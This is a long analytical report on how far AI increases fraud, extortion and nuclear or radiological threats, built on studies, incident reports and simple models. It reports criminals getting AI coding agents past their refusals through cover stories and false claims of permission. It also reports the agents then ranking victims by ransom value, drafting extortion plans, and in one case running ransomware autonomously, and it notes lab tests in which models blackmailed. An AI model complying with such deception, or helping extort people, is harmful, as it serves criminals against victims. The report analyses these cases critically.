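The study also leaves out much of what worries the police. It covers only text, while many reported frauds with AI involve fake pictures and video. The questions were fixed in advance, so the simulated criminal could not follow up on a promising answer. The experts judged from experience what a web search would have found, and nobody ran one for comparison. The newest models in the test date from 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* lists realistic audio and video, and agents that act on their own, among the institute's main concerns, and says it is hiring people to build tests for them.

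### Persuasion, phishing and real offenders

Even a fraudster who has nothing left to learn from AI models may want their help persuading people. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more relevant to fraud than a study of opinions would be, because people gave up money. But donating to a cause is quite different from sending savings to a stranger, which can trigger a warning from the bank. The findings show that AI can be very good at a skill fraudsters use, but they don't imply that it would triple fraudsters' income.

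Mai and colleagues describe a trial that comes closer to real fraud. Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen tested whether six language models would write phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into opening a link or giving away a password. The emails deceived 11% of the older volunteers who received them. That rate would be alarming across millions of people, but real phishing emails also have to get through spam filters. To measure how much AI added, we would also need to know how many of the same volunteers would have been deceived by emails a scammer wrote without AI.

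In an earlier experiment, Julian Hazell used two OpenAI models to write phishing messages for more than 600 British members of parliament. The experiment shows how easily one person can write many targeted messages. But according to Mai and colleagues, Hazell did not check whether this approach matched what criminals do.

Some criminals certainly use these tools. Mai and colleagues cite 2025 reports by Anthropic and OpenAI about people who used AI to get remote jobs under false identities, build profiles of victims and write phishing messages. Such reports are good evidence of what offenders try to do with AI, but they can't reliably show how many offenders there are, because each developer sees only its own users and catches only some of the criminals among them. Incident reports also rarely include details of which model the offenders used or how well existing defences worked.

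### More fraud without new knowledge

The UK study and the reports from developers fit together if AI mostly saves fraudsters labour. Suppose a gang has ten workers, each of whom can keep up 30 conversations a month, and one conversation in 100 ends with a victim paying $5,000. The gang makes $15,000 a month. AI then writes most of the messages, so each worker can handle 300 conversations. The messages are a bit worse, and only one conversation in 200 succeeds. The gang now has 15 victims a month and makes $75,000. (All these numbers are invented.)

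The gang learned nothing new about fraud, so a test of what information the model provides would show no uplift. The model could also have helped without answering any questions about crime, since most of the messages in a romance scam are about the weather, work and how lonely the writer feels.

If the gang's mule accounts can take only $30,000 a month before the banks close them, its income doubles instead of rising fivefold, and making the conversations cheaper would not raise it further. How much AI adds to fraud therefore depends on how hard it is to move the money, which may be one reason estimates of AI's effect vary so much. A gang that wanted to use its profits to bribe someone at a nuclear site would face the same limit.

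There is also a limit to how many people the gangs can defraud between them. If ten gangs each contact ten times as many people, many of their targets will overlap, and someone who has lost all their savings to one gang has nothing left for the next to take. People also become more suspicious, which protects them from fraud but can lead them to ignore real warnings. In Javelin's study, 55% of those who received a fraud alert from their bank did not respond, because they feared the alert was itself a scam.

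AI agents could loosen the limit on how much stolen money fraudsters can move. INTERPOL says agents can already plan and carry out complete fraud campaigns. If they can also open bank accounts and spread the proceeds across them, fraudsters will need fewer money mules. Banks try to catch this by looking for automated behaviour, but that will get harder as honest customers start letting agents shop and pay for them. Bureau reports that legitimate agents already often trigger the same alerts as criminal bots.

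## How much AI adds to blackmail and extortion

Extortion means using a threat to make someone hand over money or do something against their will. Blackmail is extortion in which the threat is to reveal a secret. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a company's files and demand money for the key, while in data extortion they copy the files and threaten to publish them. Many gangs do both to the same victim. Sexual extortion, or sextortion, uses intimate images of the victim, which an offender can use AI to fabricate from an ordinary photograph. In all these crimes, a person decides to make the threat. AI models have themselves resorted to blackmail in laboratory tests, but those tests are evidence about misalignment rather than misuse.

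Extortion victims usually know they are dealing with a criminal and pay because refusing seems worse, whereas fraud victims have to believe the criminal's story. AI's ability to impersonate a colleague or a bank therefore helps an extortionist mainly at the start, in getting something to threaten the victim with.

### What an extortionist earns

A simple formula gives an extortionist's profit:

profit = number of targets × chance that a target pays × average payment − costs

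SaferAI's ransomware model multiplies similar factors, but to estimate the damage to victims and not the gang's income.

Suppose a gang attacks 20 companies a year, one in five pays, and the average payment is $200,000 (these numbers are invented). The gang takes in $800,000, and if its costs are $300,000, it keeps $500,000. If AI lets it attack 60 companies for the same money, and the extra 40 pay as often and as much as the first 20, its profit rises to $2.1 million. But the gang probably chose the most promising companies first. If only one in ten of the extra 40 pays, and the average payment from them is $100,000, its profit rises to $900,000.

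AI probably affects blackmail and extortion most by increasing the number of targets. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, makes this point about companies that used to be too small to be worth a hacker's time. Criminals' costs are falling too. Some hackers specialise in breaking into companies and selling the access to other criminals, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, cites figures showing that the average price of this access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. AI may be part of the reason, but so may the huge supply of stolen passwords.

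AI can raise the average payment by using victims' financial records to work out how much they can afford. It has less influence on whether victims pay at all, which depends heavily on whether they have backups and trust the criminals to keep their word.

### Cases since 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the best-documented case. One criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in a data-extortion campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent looked for vulnerable networks, helped break into them and sorted the stolen files. It then studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted their financial figures.

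In the notes, the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and Anthropic says that demands occasionally exceeded $500,000. It does not say whether anyone paid. Coveware, which helps companies respond to extortion, reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that victims paid in 15% of its cases of data theft without encryption in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, two or three of the 17 would have paid, and the criminal would have received roughly $190,000 to $1.3 million if they met the demands in full.

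Anthropic concludes that one person with AI can now have the impact of a criminal team. This is plausible for the break-ins, but the report doesn't compare the campaign with a similar one run without AI. The claim is weaker for the extortion, because no victims paid.

In 2026, too, attackers often did better at the technical work than at getting paid. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes a beginner who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. He used a cover story to get past ten objections from the tools, and he asked Claude to rank his victims by how much ransom he could get from them. There is no evidence that he made any money. He reached a machine with a Bitcoin wallet worth about $4 million, but the file with its keys was encrypted.

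In July the security company Sysdig reported an attack by an AI agent it named JadePuffer. Sysdig called it "the first documented case of agentic ransomware" (Paganini, 2026, *JADEPUFFER*). The agent broke into a server, encrypted more than 1,300 records and left a ransom note. It never saved the encryption key, according to The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack*, so paying would not have recovered the data. The same article says the payment address was a placeholder copied from software documentation, but Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world's first AI-ransomware attack needed a human* calls it functional. Financial Express also reports that a person chose the target, set up the infrastructure and supplied stolen passwords.

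Experienced criminals may get more out of the same tools, because they already know how to collect a ransom. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code against six organisations in late June. At one of them, Claude ranked the databases by importance to the business. During another intrusion it refused to continue, but complied when the operator started again and falsely claimed to have permission.

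AI can also help with the negotiation. Arutz Sheva's *כך ניסו האקרים רוסים לסחוט חצי מיליון דולר מחברה ישראלית* reports that Russian hackers asked an AI agent how much an Israeli company could pay, and then demanded the $500,000 it suggested. When the company replied that such attacks usually cost $60,000 to $80,000, the agent advised the hackers to present the payment as a kind of insurance. The article doesn't report the outcome.

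The Tribune's *Anthropic tightens safeguards to prevent AI-powered phishing and data theft by hackers* (2026) describes two attacks on software providers that had far more victims than the 2025 campaign. In one, hackers took data belonging to about 200 of a provider's customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In the other, an attacker who had Claude's help with some of the tools took data from thousands of a provider's customers. The comparison with 2025 exaggerates the progress, because breaking into one provider exposed many customers at once. The article does not mention a ransom in either case.

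These cases are not a representative sample. Researchers learn most about criminals who leave their logs exposed, and a company that pays an extortionist to stay silent has a strong reason not to disclose the payment. The cases are good evidence that AI makes break-ins easier for some criminals, but they provide little evidence of how much extra money criminals make by using it.

### More attacks and fewer payments

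Ransomware gangs name their victims and publish stolen data on websites they run. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted 2,830 named victims in the third quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total so far. The firm Comparitech counted 2,627, which was 61% more than a year earlier, but the victims had confirmed only 247 of those attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026).

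The lists can grow without any increase in attacks. One gang listed most of its victims in a single batch in July, and these were apparently old cases. Gangs name victims to press them into paying, so a company that pays quickly may never appear. In Coveware's cases, the share of victims who paid fell from 36% in the second quarter of 2024 to 19% two years later. If gangs named everyone who refused, that change alone would lengthen the lists by about 27%, because they would name 81 of every 100 victims instead of 64.

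Infosecurity Magazine suggests AI as a possible explanation for the surge in ransomware attacks, but Nord Security, a security company, thinks the market is recovering after police shut down several leading gangs. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026), a Nord Security researcher adds that gangs can hit more victims when they steal data without encrypting it. The finding in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) doesn't settle whether AI explains the surge, because an attack can be linked to AI even if the gang would have carried it out anyway.

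Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found that ransomware payments fell by 8% in 2025 while the number of victims rose by 50%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026). On these figures, gangs earned 39% less per victim. The decline may shrink, because Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million as it identifies more payments.

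Estimates of how many victims pay vary widely. The security company Sophos (2026) gives by far the highest:

| Source | Victims | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Ransomware victims in 2025 | 28% or 29% |
| Coveware | Its own cases, second quarter of 2026 | 19% |
| Coveware | Its own cases of data theft without encryption, same quarter | 15% |
| Sophos | Victims whose data the attackers had encrypted | 48% |

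Sophos says its figure is close to the average of the past four years. Perhaps companies that need a key still pay about as often as before, and the overall rate has fallen because more gangs only steal data. A company that pays for a key can test it straight away, but it cannot check whether criminals have deleted their copies of its files. When police raided the LockBit gang in 2024, they found data that it had promised to delete. Coveware advises against relying on such promises, and expects some gangs to go back to simpler methods with more predictable income.

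The amounts paid also vary widely from quarter to quarter. Among Coveware's clients who paid, the average payment in the second quarter of 2026 was $1.88 million and the median only $150,000, because a few law firms paid very large sums to protect their clients' secrets. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that in the third quarter the average fell to $1.03 million while the median rose to $400,000. Multiplying the averages by the payment rates gives about $360,000 per case in the second quarter and $200,000 in the third. A change that large in three months could easily hide any effect of AI on extortionists' income.

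If AI makes attacks cheaper but leaves victims no more willing to pay, we would expect more attacks and lower income per attack. A gang needs 100 attacks to get 36 payments when 36% of victims pay, but about 190 when only 19% pay, and AI can help it carry out the extra 90. Cheaper stolen passwords and new gangs could produce the same pattern without AI.

Payments can fall without the harm falling, because a company that refuses to pay still has to repair its systems. Sophos puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million per incident, 11% more than a year earlier. AI could therefore do a lot of damage through extortion even if it doesn't make extortionists much money.

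### Sexual extortion and fabricated images

The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion in 2025 and referred over 5,700 of them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), according to CyberScoop (2026). PPC Land reports that extortion was the most common crime among complainants aged 17 or younger, with 5,151 complaints.

Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports 89,129 complaints of extortion of all kinds. CyberScoop puts the losses at $122.5 million, or about $1,400 per complaint. That is very little compared with investment scams, but money is a poor measure of the harm sextortion does to children. Some offenders do not want money. The FBI is investigating a violent online group called 764, which it says coerces children into harming themselves.

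These figures do not show how many offenders used fabricated images. In principle, fabrication could greatly increase the number of targets, because the offender no longer has to persuade anyone to send a real picture. To take invented numbers, suppose an offender contacts 1,000 people, 20 send a picture, and a quarter of those, five people, pay when threatened. With fabricated pictures he could threaten all 1,000. Even if only one in 100 paid, he would have ten paying victims, and he would have frightened 980 more people.

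Convincing fakes could also make blackmail less effective. Once people know they are easy to make, a victim can claim that a genuine picture is fake, which weakens the threat to publish it. If this cut the share of victims who pay from one in four to one in ten, an offender would need two and a half times as many targets to earn the same amount.

How much it helps victims to claim that material is fake depends on who would see it. A teenager may dread the mockery even if every classmate knows that the picture is fake. A company can hardly deny that stolen customer records are genuine when customers can check their own details, and denial does not restore encrypted files. The fall in ransomware payments is therefore not evidence that victims have started to benefit from the spread of fakes. Denial also helps the guilty, such as an official who was genuinely filmed taking a bribe.

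Removing the images also weakens the threat, whether they are real or fake. NCMEC offers a free service that helps people remove explicit images of themselves from the internet.

### What simulated attacks imply

The British government assessment mentioned earlier found that AI's ability to attack computer networks was doubling every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in a year. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. The company restricts access to the model's full abilities.

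Success in a simulation shows that a model can carry out a series of technical steps, each of which depends on the last. A criminal who has such a model needs fewer skilled accomplices. It is less clear how often the model would succeed against a company whose staff are watching for intruders, or how often it would make a mistake that gives the criminal away. In the real intrusions of June 2026, Claude made a firewall at an Australian energy company unreachable, which is likely to attract attention. A simulation also cannot show whether a victim would pay.

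OpenAI's decision similarly concerns what a model could do for an attacker, not how many attackers are using it. Criminals can get other models that have no safeguards. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found more than 11,000 of these on the platform Hugging Face, though they are much less capable than Astra. The criminals in the cases above mostly used commercial models and lied to them. As commercial models improve, the same lies will get criminals more capable help unless developers get better at detecting them.

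AI will most likely lead to more break-ins, with more of them carried out by people who could not have managed one before. If victims' willingness to pay keeps falling, the criminals' income could grow much more slowly than the damage they cause.

### Coercing insiders

Some ransomware gangs already try to recruit insiders, but with bribes. According to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), a member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15% of a ransom, and later 25%, for access to the broadcaster's network. Other criminals don't recruit an insider and instead walk into law firms pretending to be IT staff.

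In its 2025 report, Anthropic describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to pass as programmers and to get and keep well-paid remote jobs, to fund the country's weapons programmes. This is a known case of AI-assisted deception being used to raise money for weapons, but the scheme is run by a state and involves no blackmail.

Anthropic's extortion case comes closer to the coercion of insiders. The criminal stole files from organisations including a defence contractor and a financial institution, and Claude wrote plans that included the option of extorting individuals whose details were in the files. Anthropic does not report that the criminal tried this.

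The rest is conjecture, since nobody in these cases used AI to blackmail a bank employee into approving a transfer, or a guard into opening a door at a nuclear site. Such demands also differ from a demand for money. Someone who pays to keep an affair quiet can hope that the matter will end there, but someone who helps to steal nuclear material faces a long prison sentence, which is worse than having the affair exposed.

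AI's main advantage, the ability to threaten many people cheaply, would also be of little use at a site where only a few dozen people have the right access. Suppose AI finds damaging secrets about six of them instead of one. If each has a 5% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does so rises from 5% to about 26%. But if half of those who refuse report the threat, the chance that the site's managers hear about it rises from under 50% to about 98%. (These numbers are invented, and assume that the six decide independently.)

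A large bank is a more promising target, because thousands of employees may be able to look up an account or approve a payment, and the gang can threaten staff at many branches. A single employee who gives in could also help the gang move stolen money, which is often the hardest part of fraud.

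## Threats involving nuclear and radioactive materials

A gang that had become rich from fraud and found an insider willing to help could try to obtain a nuclear explosive, sabotage a nuclear plant, or build a radiological device (often called a dirty bomb), which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It could also falsely claim to have done one of these things. These four threats make very different demands on an offender, so AI could matter a lot for one and hardly at all for another.

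### Four kinds of threat

Of the four threats, a nuclear explosive would do by far the most damage and is the hardest to carry out. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), Case Lackner and Kara (2025) consider a modern nuclear weapon probably beyond any non-state group, but they think such a group might build a crude one using public information. If so, the main obstacle is getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium, most of which is kept under armed guard.

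Material for a dirty bomb is much easier to find than material for a nuclear bomb, because hospitals and factories use radioactive sources every day. Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, wrote that it was a matter of when, not if, terrorists would set off a dirty bomb. Eight years later, no one is known to have done so.

An accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia gives some idea of the harm a dirty bomb could do. In 1987 scavengers took a radiation source from an abandoned clinic and broke it open. Four people died, and the authorities checked more than 100,000 people for contamination. A dirty bomb might similarly kill few people but frighten many. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) lists panic, lasting economic disruption and political upheaval among the likely results, even with few immediate casualties.

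A saboteur has to reach the systems that keep a nuclear plant safe, but does not have to remove any material. The worst outcome would be a large release of radiation, as at Chernobyl in 1986. About 30 people died there within months, and governments moved around 350,000 people from their homes. UN agencies later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation. Unlike the Chernobyl reactor, most reactors have a strong building around them to contain a release. Sabotage is a poor way to make money, since intruders inside a plant would struggle to hold out for days while a government decides whether to pay.

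A false nuclear or radiological threat can do harm if people believe it. In January 2018, officials in Hawaii mistakenly sent out a warning of a missile attack and took 38 minutes to correct it, while people hid in garages and said goodbye to their families. A hoaxer who caused a similar panic in a large city might get people killed in road accidents, even without any radioactive material.

### What experts found in 2025 and 2026

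*Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) states most directly that AI changes little about the main obstacle for an offender, which is access to high-quality nuclear material, not knowledge. It also concludes that AI is more likely to speed up existing threats than to create new ones. The paper comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025 the Forum held workshops with VCDNP for experts on AI and on nuclear security.

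The Forum thinks AI might help an attacker piece together scattered public information about a site, plan an attack, and produce convincing messages to deceive or recruit staff. Case Lackner and Kara, who drew on the same workshops, expect AI to help mostly while attackers are choosing a target and making plans. An attack on the most important sites would still require someone to get inside.

The worry about public information is plausible. Nuclear operators publish a great deal for regulators, courts and local residents, and until recently few people had the patience or expertise to put it all together. But some experts in the workshops pointed out that older software could also search large amounts of data quickly, and nobody there measured how much more an attacker would learn from the newest models. Such a test would be hard to run because AI developers lack the classified information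 needed to judge whether a model's answer was right.

Safeguards against nuclear and radiological misuse are harder to design than in biology, where some knowledge is dangerous by itself. Questions about a nuclear site may look like questions about any other large building, so a filter that catches questions about weapon design could miss them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that focusing on testing and strengthening the sites may be better than focusing on what AI models can do. Case Lackner and Kara reach a similar view. They want developers to stop models from working out sensitive facts about nuclear sites, but expect most of the burden to fall on the people who protect those sites, partly because anyone can disable the safeguards on an open-weight model.

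That conclusion is convenient for the Forum's members, who would otherwise have to do more of the work themselves, and the Forum funded the workshops behind the VCDNP paper. The conclusion is still probably right, since Bunn and the National Academies, who had no AI products to protect, reached much the same view of the material years earlier.

A more serious limit is that the workshops dealt with material that could be used in a nuclear explosive and sabotage that would cause a major release, but left out the radioactive sources in hospitals and factories. Their reassuring conclusion about access therefore does not apply to dirty bombs. If anything, these sources are likely to be less well protected, because the usual policy is to give the most dangerous material the strictest protection.

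The Federation of American Scientists, an American think tank, considered these threats after a series of meetings with more than 300 people. It thinks AI is unlikely to let groups other than states build advanced nuclear weapons in the near term. But it expects AI to help with dirty bombs and attacks on nuclear infrastructure by making complex operations easier to plan and coordinate, and thinks AI could make threats involving existing material more effective. Offenders would then have less trouble with knowledge and organisation, and their main obstacle would be getting the material. That is still very hard for a nuclear explosive but easier for a dirty bomb, so help with planning could make more difference to dirty bombs.

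The Federation does not estimate how much more likely AI makes any of this. Its funding came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, so its possible bias is in the opposite direction from the Forum's.

Some experts doubt that nuclear material will remain so hard to get. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation. Several were seriously concerned that AI, combined with advanced manufacturing, could make it easier to enrich uranium in secret. An offender who could do this would not need to steal the material. One interviewee noted that a weapons programme needs far less enrichment capacity than a nuclear power programme, so a secret plant could be much smaller than a commercial one.

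The same interviewees stressed how hard it is to create and run a nuclear weapons programme. Shaw and colleagues describe their findings as a range of opinions rather than a consensus, and they did not set out to study how AI might help weak groups. The concern is therefore mainly about governments.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, make a more detailed argument about governments. (This is David Allison, not the Graham Allison who forecast nuclear terrorism.) They think AI could replace some of the practical know-how that scientists normally learn from each other, and help a state to hide its work. They compare two quantities:

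advantage = ability to hide a weapons programme − ability to detect one

In Allison and Herzog's model, hiding starts at 20 and detection at 50, so inspectors begin 30 points ahead. AI then improves hiding quickly and smoothly, driven by commercial demand, while detection improves in occasional jumps after a crisis. The scale is invented, and Allison and Herzog do not offer the numbers as predictions. If hiding gained 10 points a year and detection none, hiding would catch up in three years, but nobody knows what a point corresponds to in the real world. They also cite the more sceptical view that states have often struggled to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes.

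According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants at a meeting that February were most worried about AI in the systems that governments use to command their own nuclear weapons. AI could shorten the time leaders have to think or contribute to a false alarm, and either could end in disaster without anyone misusing AI.

These experts disagree less than they seem to about the gang in the example. Those who fear secret enrichment are mostly thinking of countries, which have land, engineers and years to spend. None of the four organisations claims that AI would give a group of fraudsters a nuclear explosive. They disagree more about how long the present barriers will last, and they have very little to measure. Dirty bombs pose a possible danger that the workshops did not examine and that the Federation described without testing.

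### Material already outside official control

A gang could avoid the guards if someone else had already stolen the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a database of incidents that governments report. By the end of 2024 it held about 4,400 incidents since 1993, and trafficking or malicious use was confirmed or likely in about 350 of them. Most of the rest involved things like lost equipment and contaminated scrap metal.

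Fewer than 20 of the trafficking cases (at most 6%, and under 0.5% of all incidents) involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium that could be used in a weapon, and most of those involved only grams. A headline about thousands of nuclear trafficking incidents therefore greatly exaggerates the danger of a nuclear explosive, though the incidents are more relevant to dirty bombs.

The database includes only what governments find and choose to report. In *Estimating the Amount of Nuclear Weapon-usable Material Outside Government Control*, Stanev and Fetter (2017) used several statistical methods to infer the hidden total from seizures. They estimated that between 90 and 250 kilograms of weapon-usable material were outside official control, enough for up to ten weapons. If police catch mainly careless sellers, or mainly sellers they have tricked into making an offer, the seizures are a poor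 guide to the rest. Stanev and Fetter warn that their estimate is very uncertain and may be biased.

Even if the estimate is right, the material may be in many small lots, and some of the people holding it may not be trying to sell. A buyer also has to avoid fraud. For decades, sellers have offered "red mercury", a supposed ingredient for nuclear weapons that does not exist. AI could help sellers forge laboratory certificates and photographs, which would make it even harder to buy real plutonium in this market.

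Allison reports that the number of states with weapons-usable nuclear material fell from 52 in 1991 to 24 by 2016. Ukraine gave up the last of its material in 2012, two years before Russia invaded Crimea. But American and Russian cooperation on guarding nuclear material largely collapsed after that invasion, and North Korea and Pakistan have been building up their arsenals.

### Whether crime could pay for a nuclear threat

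North Korea is the best evidence that money from cybercrime can support a nuclear weapons programme. In 2024 the UN panel that monitored sanctions on the country said it was investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion, or roughly $430 million a year. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from a single exchange, Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The panel also cited estimates that North Koreans in remote technology jobs, many under false identities, earn between $250 million and $600 million a year for the government. The fraudulent programmers who used Claude were part of the same kind of scheme.

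One government told the panel that cybercrime paid for 40% of North Korea's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Another said cybercrime brought in about half of the country's foreign currency. Neither government published its method, so the figures are best read as rough intelligence estimates.

The 40% figure also doesn't show how much smaller the programmes would be without the crime. Suppose they cost a hypothetical $1 billion a year and stolen money pays for $400 million of that. If the thefts stopped, the government might move $300 million from other spending, such as food imports, and cut the weapons budget by only 10%.

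North Korea developed nuclear weapons before most of its cryptocurrency thefts. It tested its first device in 2006 and had carried out six tests by September 2017. It relied on its own reactor and uranium, which no police force could shut down or seize. The stolen money probably helps it build more weapons and missiles despite sanctions, but a gang with the same income would still have no reactor.

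North Korea could also matter to a gang as a seller of nuclear material. Allison thinks it is the country most likely to sell, and argues that tighter sanctions increase the temptation by leaving the government short of cash. If he is right, successful cybercrime might slightly reduce the chance of a sale, because a government with stolen billions has less need of the money.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more of the resources a criminal group would need. Estimates of its wealth range from a few hundred million dollars to more than $1 billion. It recruited scientists and had a large following in Russia, where it looked for weapons. In 1993 it bought a remote sheep farm in Western Australia and searched for uranium there. One senior member's notes included a question about the price of a nuclear warhead.

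The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought a nuclear weapon but never obtained one. It turned to chemical weapons, and in March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, killing more than a dozen people. More money would probably not have got it a nuclear weapon. It had no seller, and uranium ore from its Australian sheep farm would have been useless without the kind of enrichment industry that has taken states years to build. The police also left the cult largely alone until shortly before the attack, and few groups could count on that now.

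AI might have helped Aum with one of its weaknesses, poor organisation. Allison calls organisation the Achilles heel of terrorists. He traces much of al-Qaeda's success at making bombs to a single man, and warns that the danger could change overnight if terrorists became more competent. A capable AI agent could take over some of the planning that depends on such rare people. This is a good reason not to assume that future groups will be as disorganised as past ones, but Aum would not have found a warhead even with better planning.

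In the case of Takeshi Ebisawa, the nuclear material for sale was real. American prosecutors describe him as a leader of the yakuza, Japan's organised crime groups. In January 2025 he pleaded guilty in New York to trafficking nuclear material from Myanmar, along with drug and weapons offences. He had offered the material to an undercover American agent who he believed was working with an Iranian general.

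Tests on samples found uranium, thorium and weapons-grade plutonium. Prosecutors said the plutonium would suit a weapon if someone produced enough of it, but they did not claim that Ebisawa had enough. He presented the deal as a way for the leader of an insurgent group in Myanmar to raise money for conventional weapons.

Here the nuclear material was supposed to pay for the other crimes, which reverses the order of events in the gang's plan. The supposed buyer seemed to have plenty of money, yet no state or terrorist group received anything. A real buyer would have faced the same problem, since a seller who offers plutonium may also be a police officer. Wealth does not help a buyer tell real sellers from police, and it may attract more police.

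Money was not the main limit on getting a nuclear explosive in any of the three cases. It matters more for bribes, but a gang may not need a fortune for those, and it may not need bribes at all if it can coerce staff. Allison mentions that people linked to the Islamic State attacks of 2015 had surveillance footage connected with a Belgian nuclear research centre. According to press reports at the time, a hidden camera had filmed the home of one of the centre's senior staff. Nobody has established what the footage was for, but it could have been meant to help with a kidnapping or a threat to the family.

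Shaw and colleagues report that AI could make this kind of targeting easier. Employers vet nuclear staff for debts, addictions and divided loyalties, assuming that an enemy's actions don't affect how vulnerable a person is. An enemy with enough personal data could look for weaknesses that the vetting missed, or create new ones, for example through a false romance. The interviewees were mainly concerned about the people who operate nuclear weapons. The same methods could work on staff at a civilian site, though, as with blackmail, the target might report the approach.

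### Nuclear hoaxes

People have been making false nuclear threats for more than fifty years. In 1970 officials in Orlando, Florida, received a letter from someone who claimed to have a hydrogen bomb, demanded $1 million and enclosed a drawing of the bomb. They took the threat seriously until the police found that a 14-year-old boy had written the letter.

In 1974 an extortionist threatened Boston with a nuclear bomb and demanded $200,000. The FBI left out a bag of fake money, but nobody collected it. The American government then set up a specialist team to search for nuclear devices. By one widely repeated count, the team learned of 125 threats over the following decades and went out to investigate about 30 of them. All the threats were false.

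One offender did have radioactive material. In 1979 he stole low-enriched uranium from a nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, where he worked for a contractor. The uranium could not be used in a weapon without further enrichment. He sent the plant's manager a sample and demanded $100,000, threatening to scatter the rest in an American city. The FBI caught him within days.

In 1995 Chechen rebels told a Russian television crew where to find a container of radioactive material they had left in a Moscow park. They did not set off a device, but showing that they could get radioactive material into the capital was enough to make news around the world.

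AI could help make a more convincing threat than the Orlando boy's drawing, with a letter that sounds like the work of a physicist and a video of what appears to be a bomb. A gang that had stolen real documents from a nuclear company could include those too. AI could also make it as easy to threaten fifty cities as one. The Federation of American Scientists makes the related point that governments may react to what they believe a rival's AI can do, whether or not the belief is true.

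A convincing nuclear threat is weaker evidence of a real bomb when anyone can use AI to write one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that officials receive 1,000 hoaxes for every real threat, and that the real threat always looks convincing. If 5% of the hoaxes also look convincing, officials have 51 convincing threats to consider, one of them real. If AI raises that share to 50%, they have 501, and still only one is real. The chance that a convincing threat is real would fall from about 2% to 0.2%.

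Officials would then have good reason to ask for physical evidence, such as a sample of the material, which AI cannot fabricate. They can also check whether any material is missing. Specialists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California have assessed nuclear threats since the 1970s, looking at the writer's psychology as well as the technical claims. They may learn less from a threat if an AI system wrote most of it.

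Hoaxes could still do much more harm. If officials felt obliged to investigate every convincing threat in the example, they would have ten times as much work. They might also become so used to hoaxes that they responded too slowly to the one real threat, as the guards at Y-12 did after too many false alarms. A hoax could also cause panic without fooling specialists, because a fake video could reach millions of people before anyone had finished checking whether a storage site was missing anything.

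A hoaxer who wants money also has to collect it. The boy in Orlando, the extortionist in Boston and the thief in North Carolina all failed to do so. Collecting a ransom in cryptocurrency is easier than picking up a bag left in a park, but a ransom for a city would attract far more investigators than the average ransomware payment. AI will probably make nuclear hoaxes more common and more convincing, but it is much less clear that hoaxers will make much money from them.

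### Bunn's model with more capable offenders

Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism can show how much AI's help would matter at different steps. The table shows the results with his original figures, with one figure changed at a time, and with three of the changes combined. Bunn did not make these calculations, and the new values are invented.

| What changes | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Attempts per year | Chance of an attack in ten years |
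|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.6% | 0.6 | 29% |
| Theft with an insider's help works 40% of the time instead of 30% | 6.4% | 0.6 | 33% |
| Buying on the black market works 40% of the time instead of 20% | 7.3% | 0.6 | 36% |
| A group with material makes a working device 60% of the time instead of 40% | 8.4% | 0.6 | 41% |
| There are four capable groups instead of two | 5.6% | 1.2 | 50% |
| The last three changes together | 10.9% | 1.2 | 75% |

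This is a sensitivity test of the model, not a forecast. The order of the rows also depends on the size of the changes. Doubling the chance of making a working device, from 40% to 80%, would give a ten-year figure of 51%, slightly above the result of doubling the number of groups. Doubling the success rate on the black market has a modest effect because that is only one of four routes to the material, while all four require making a device.

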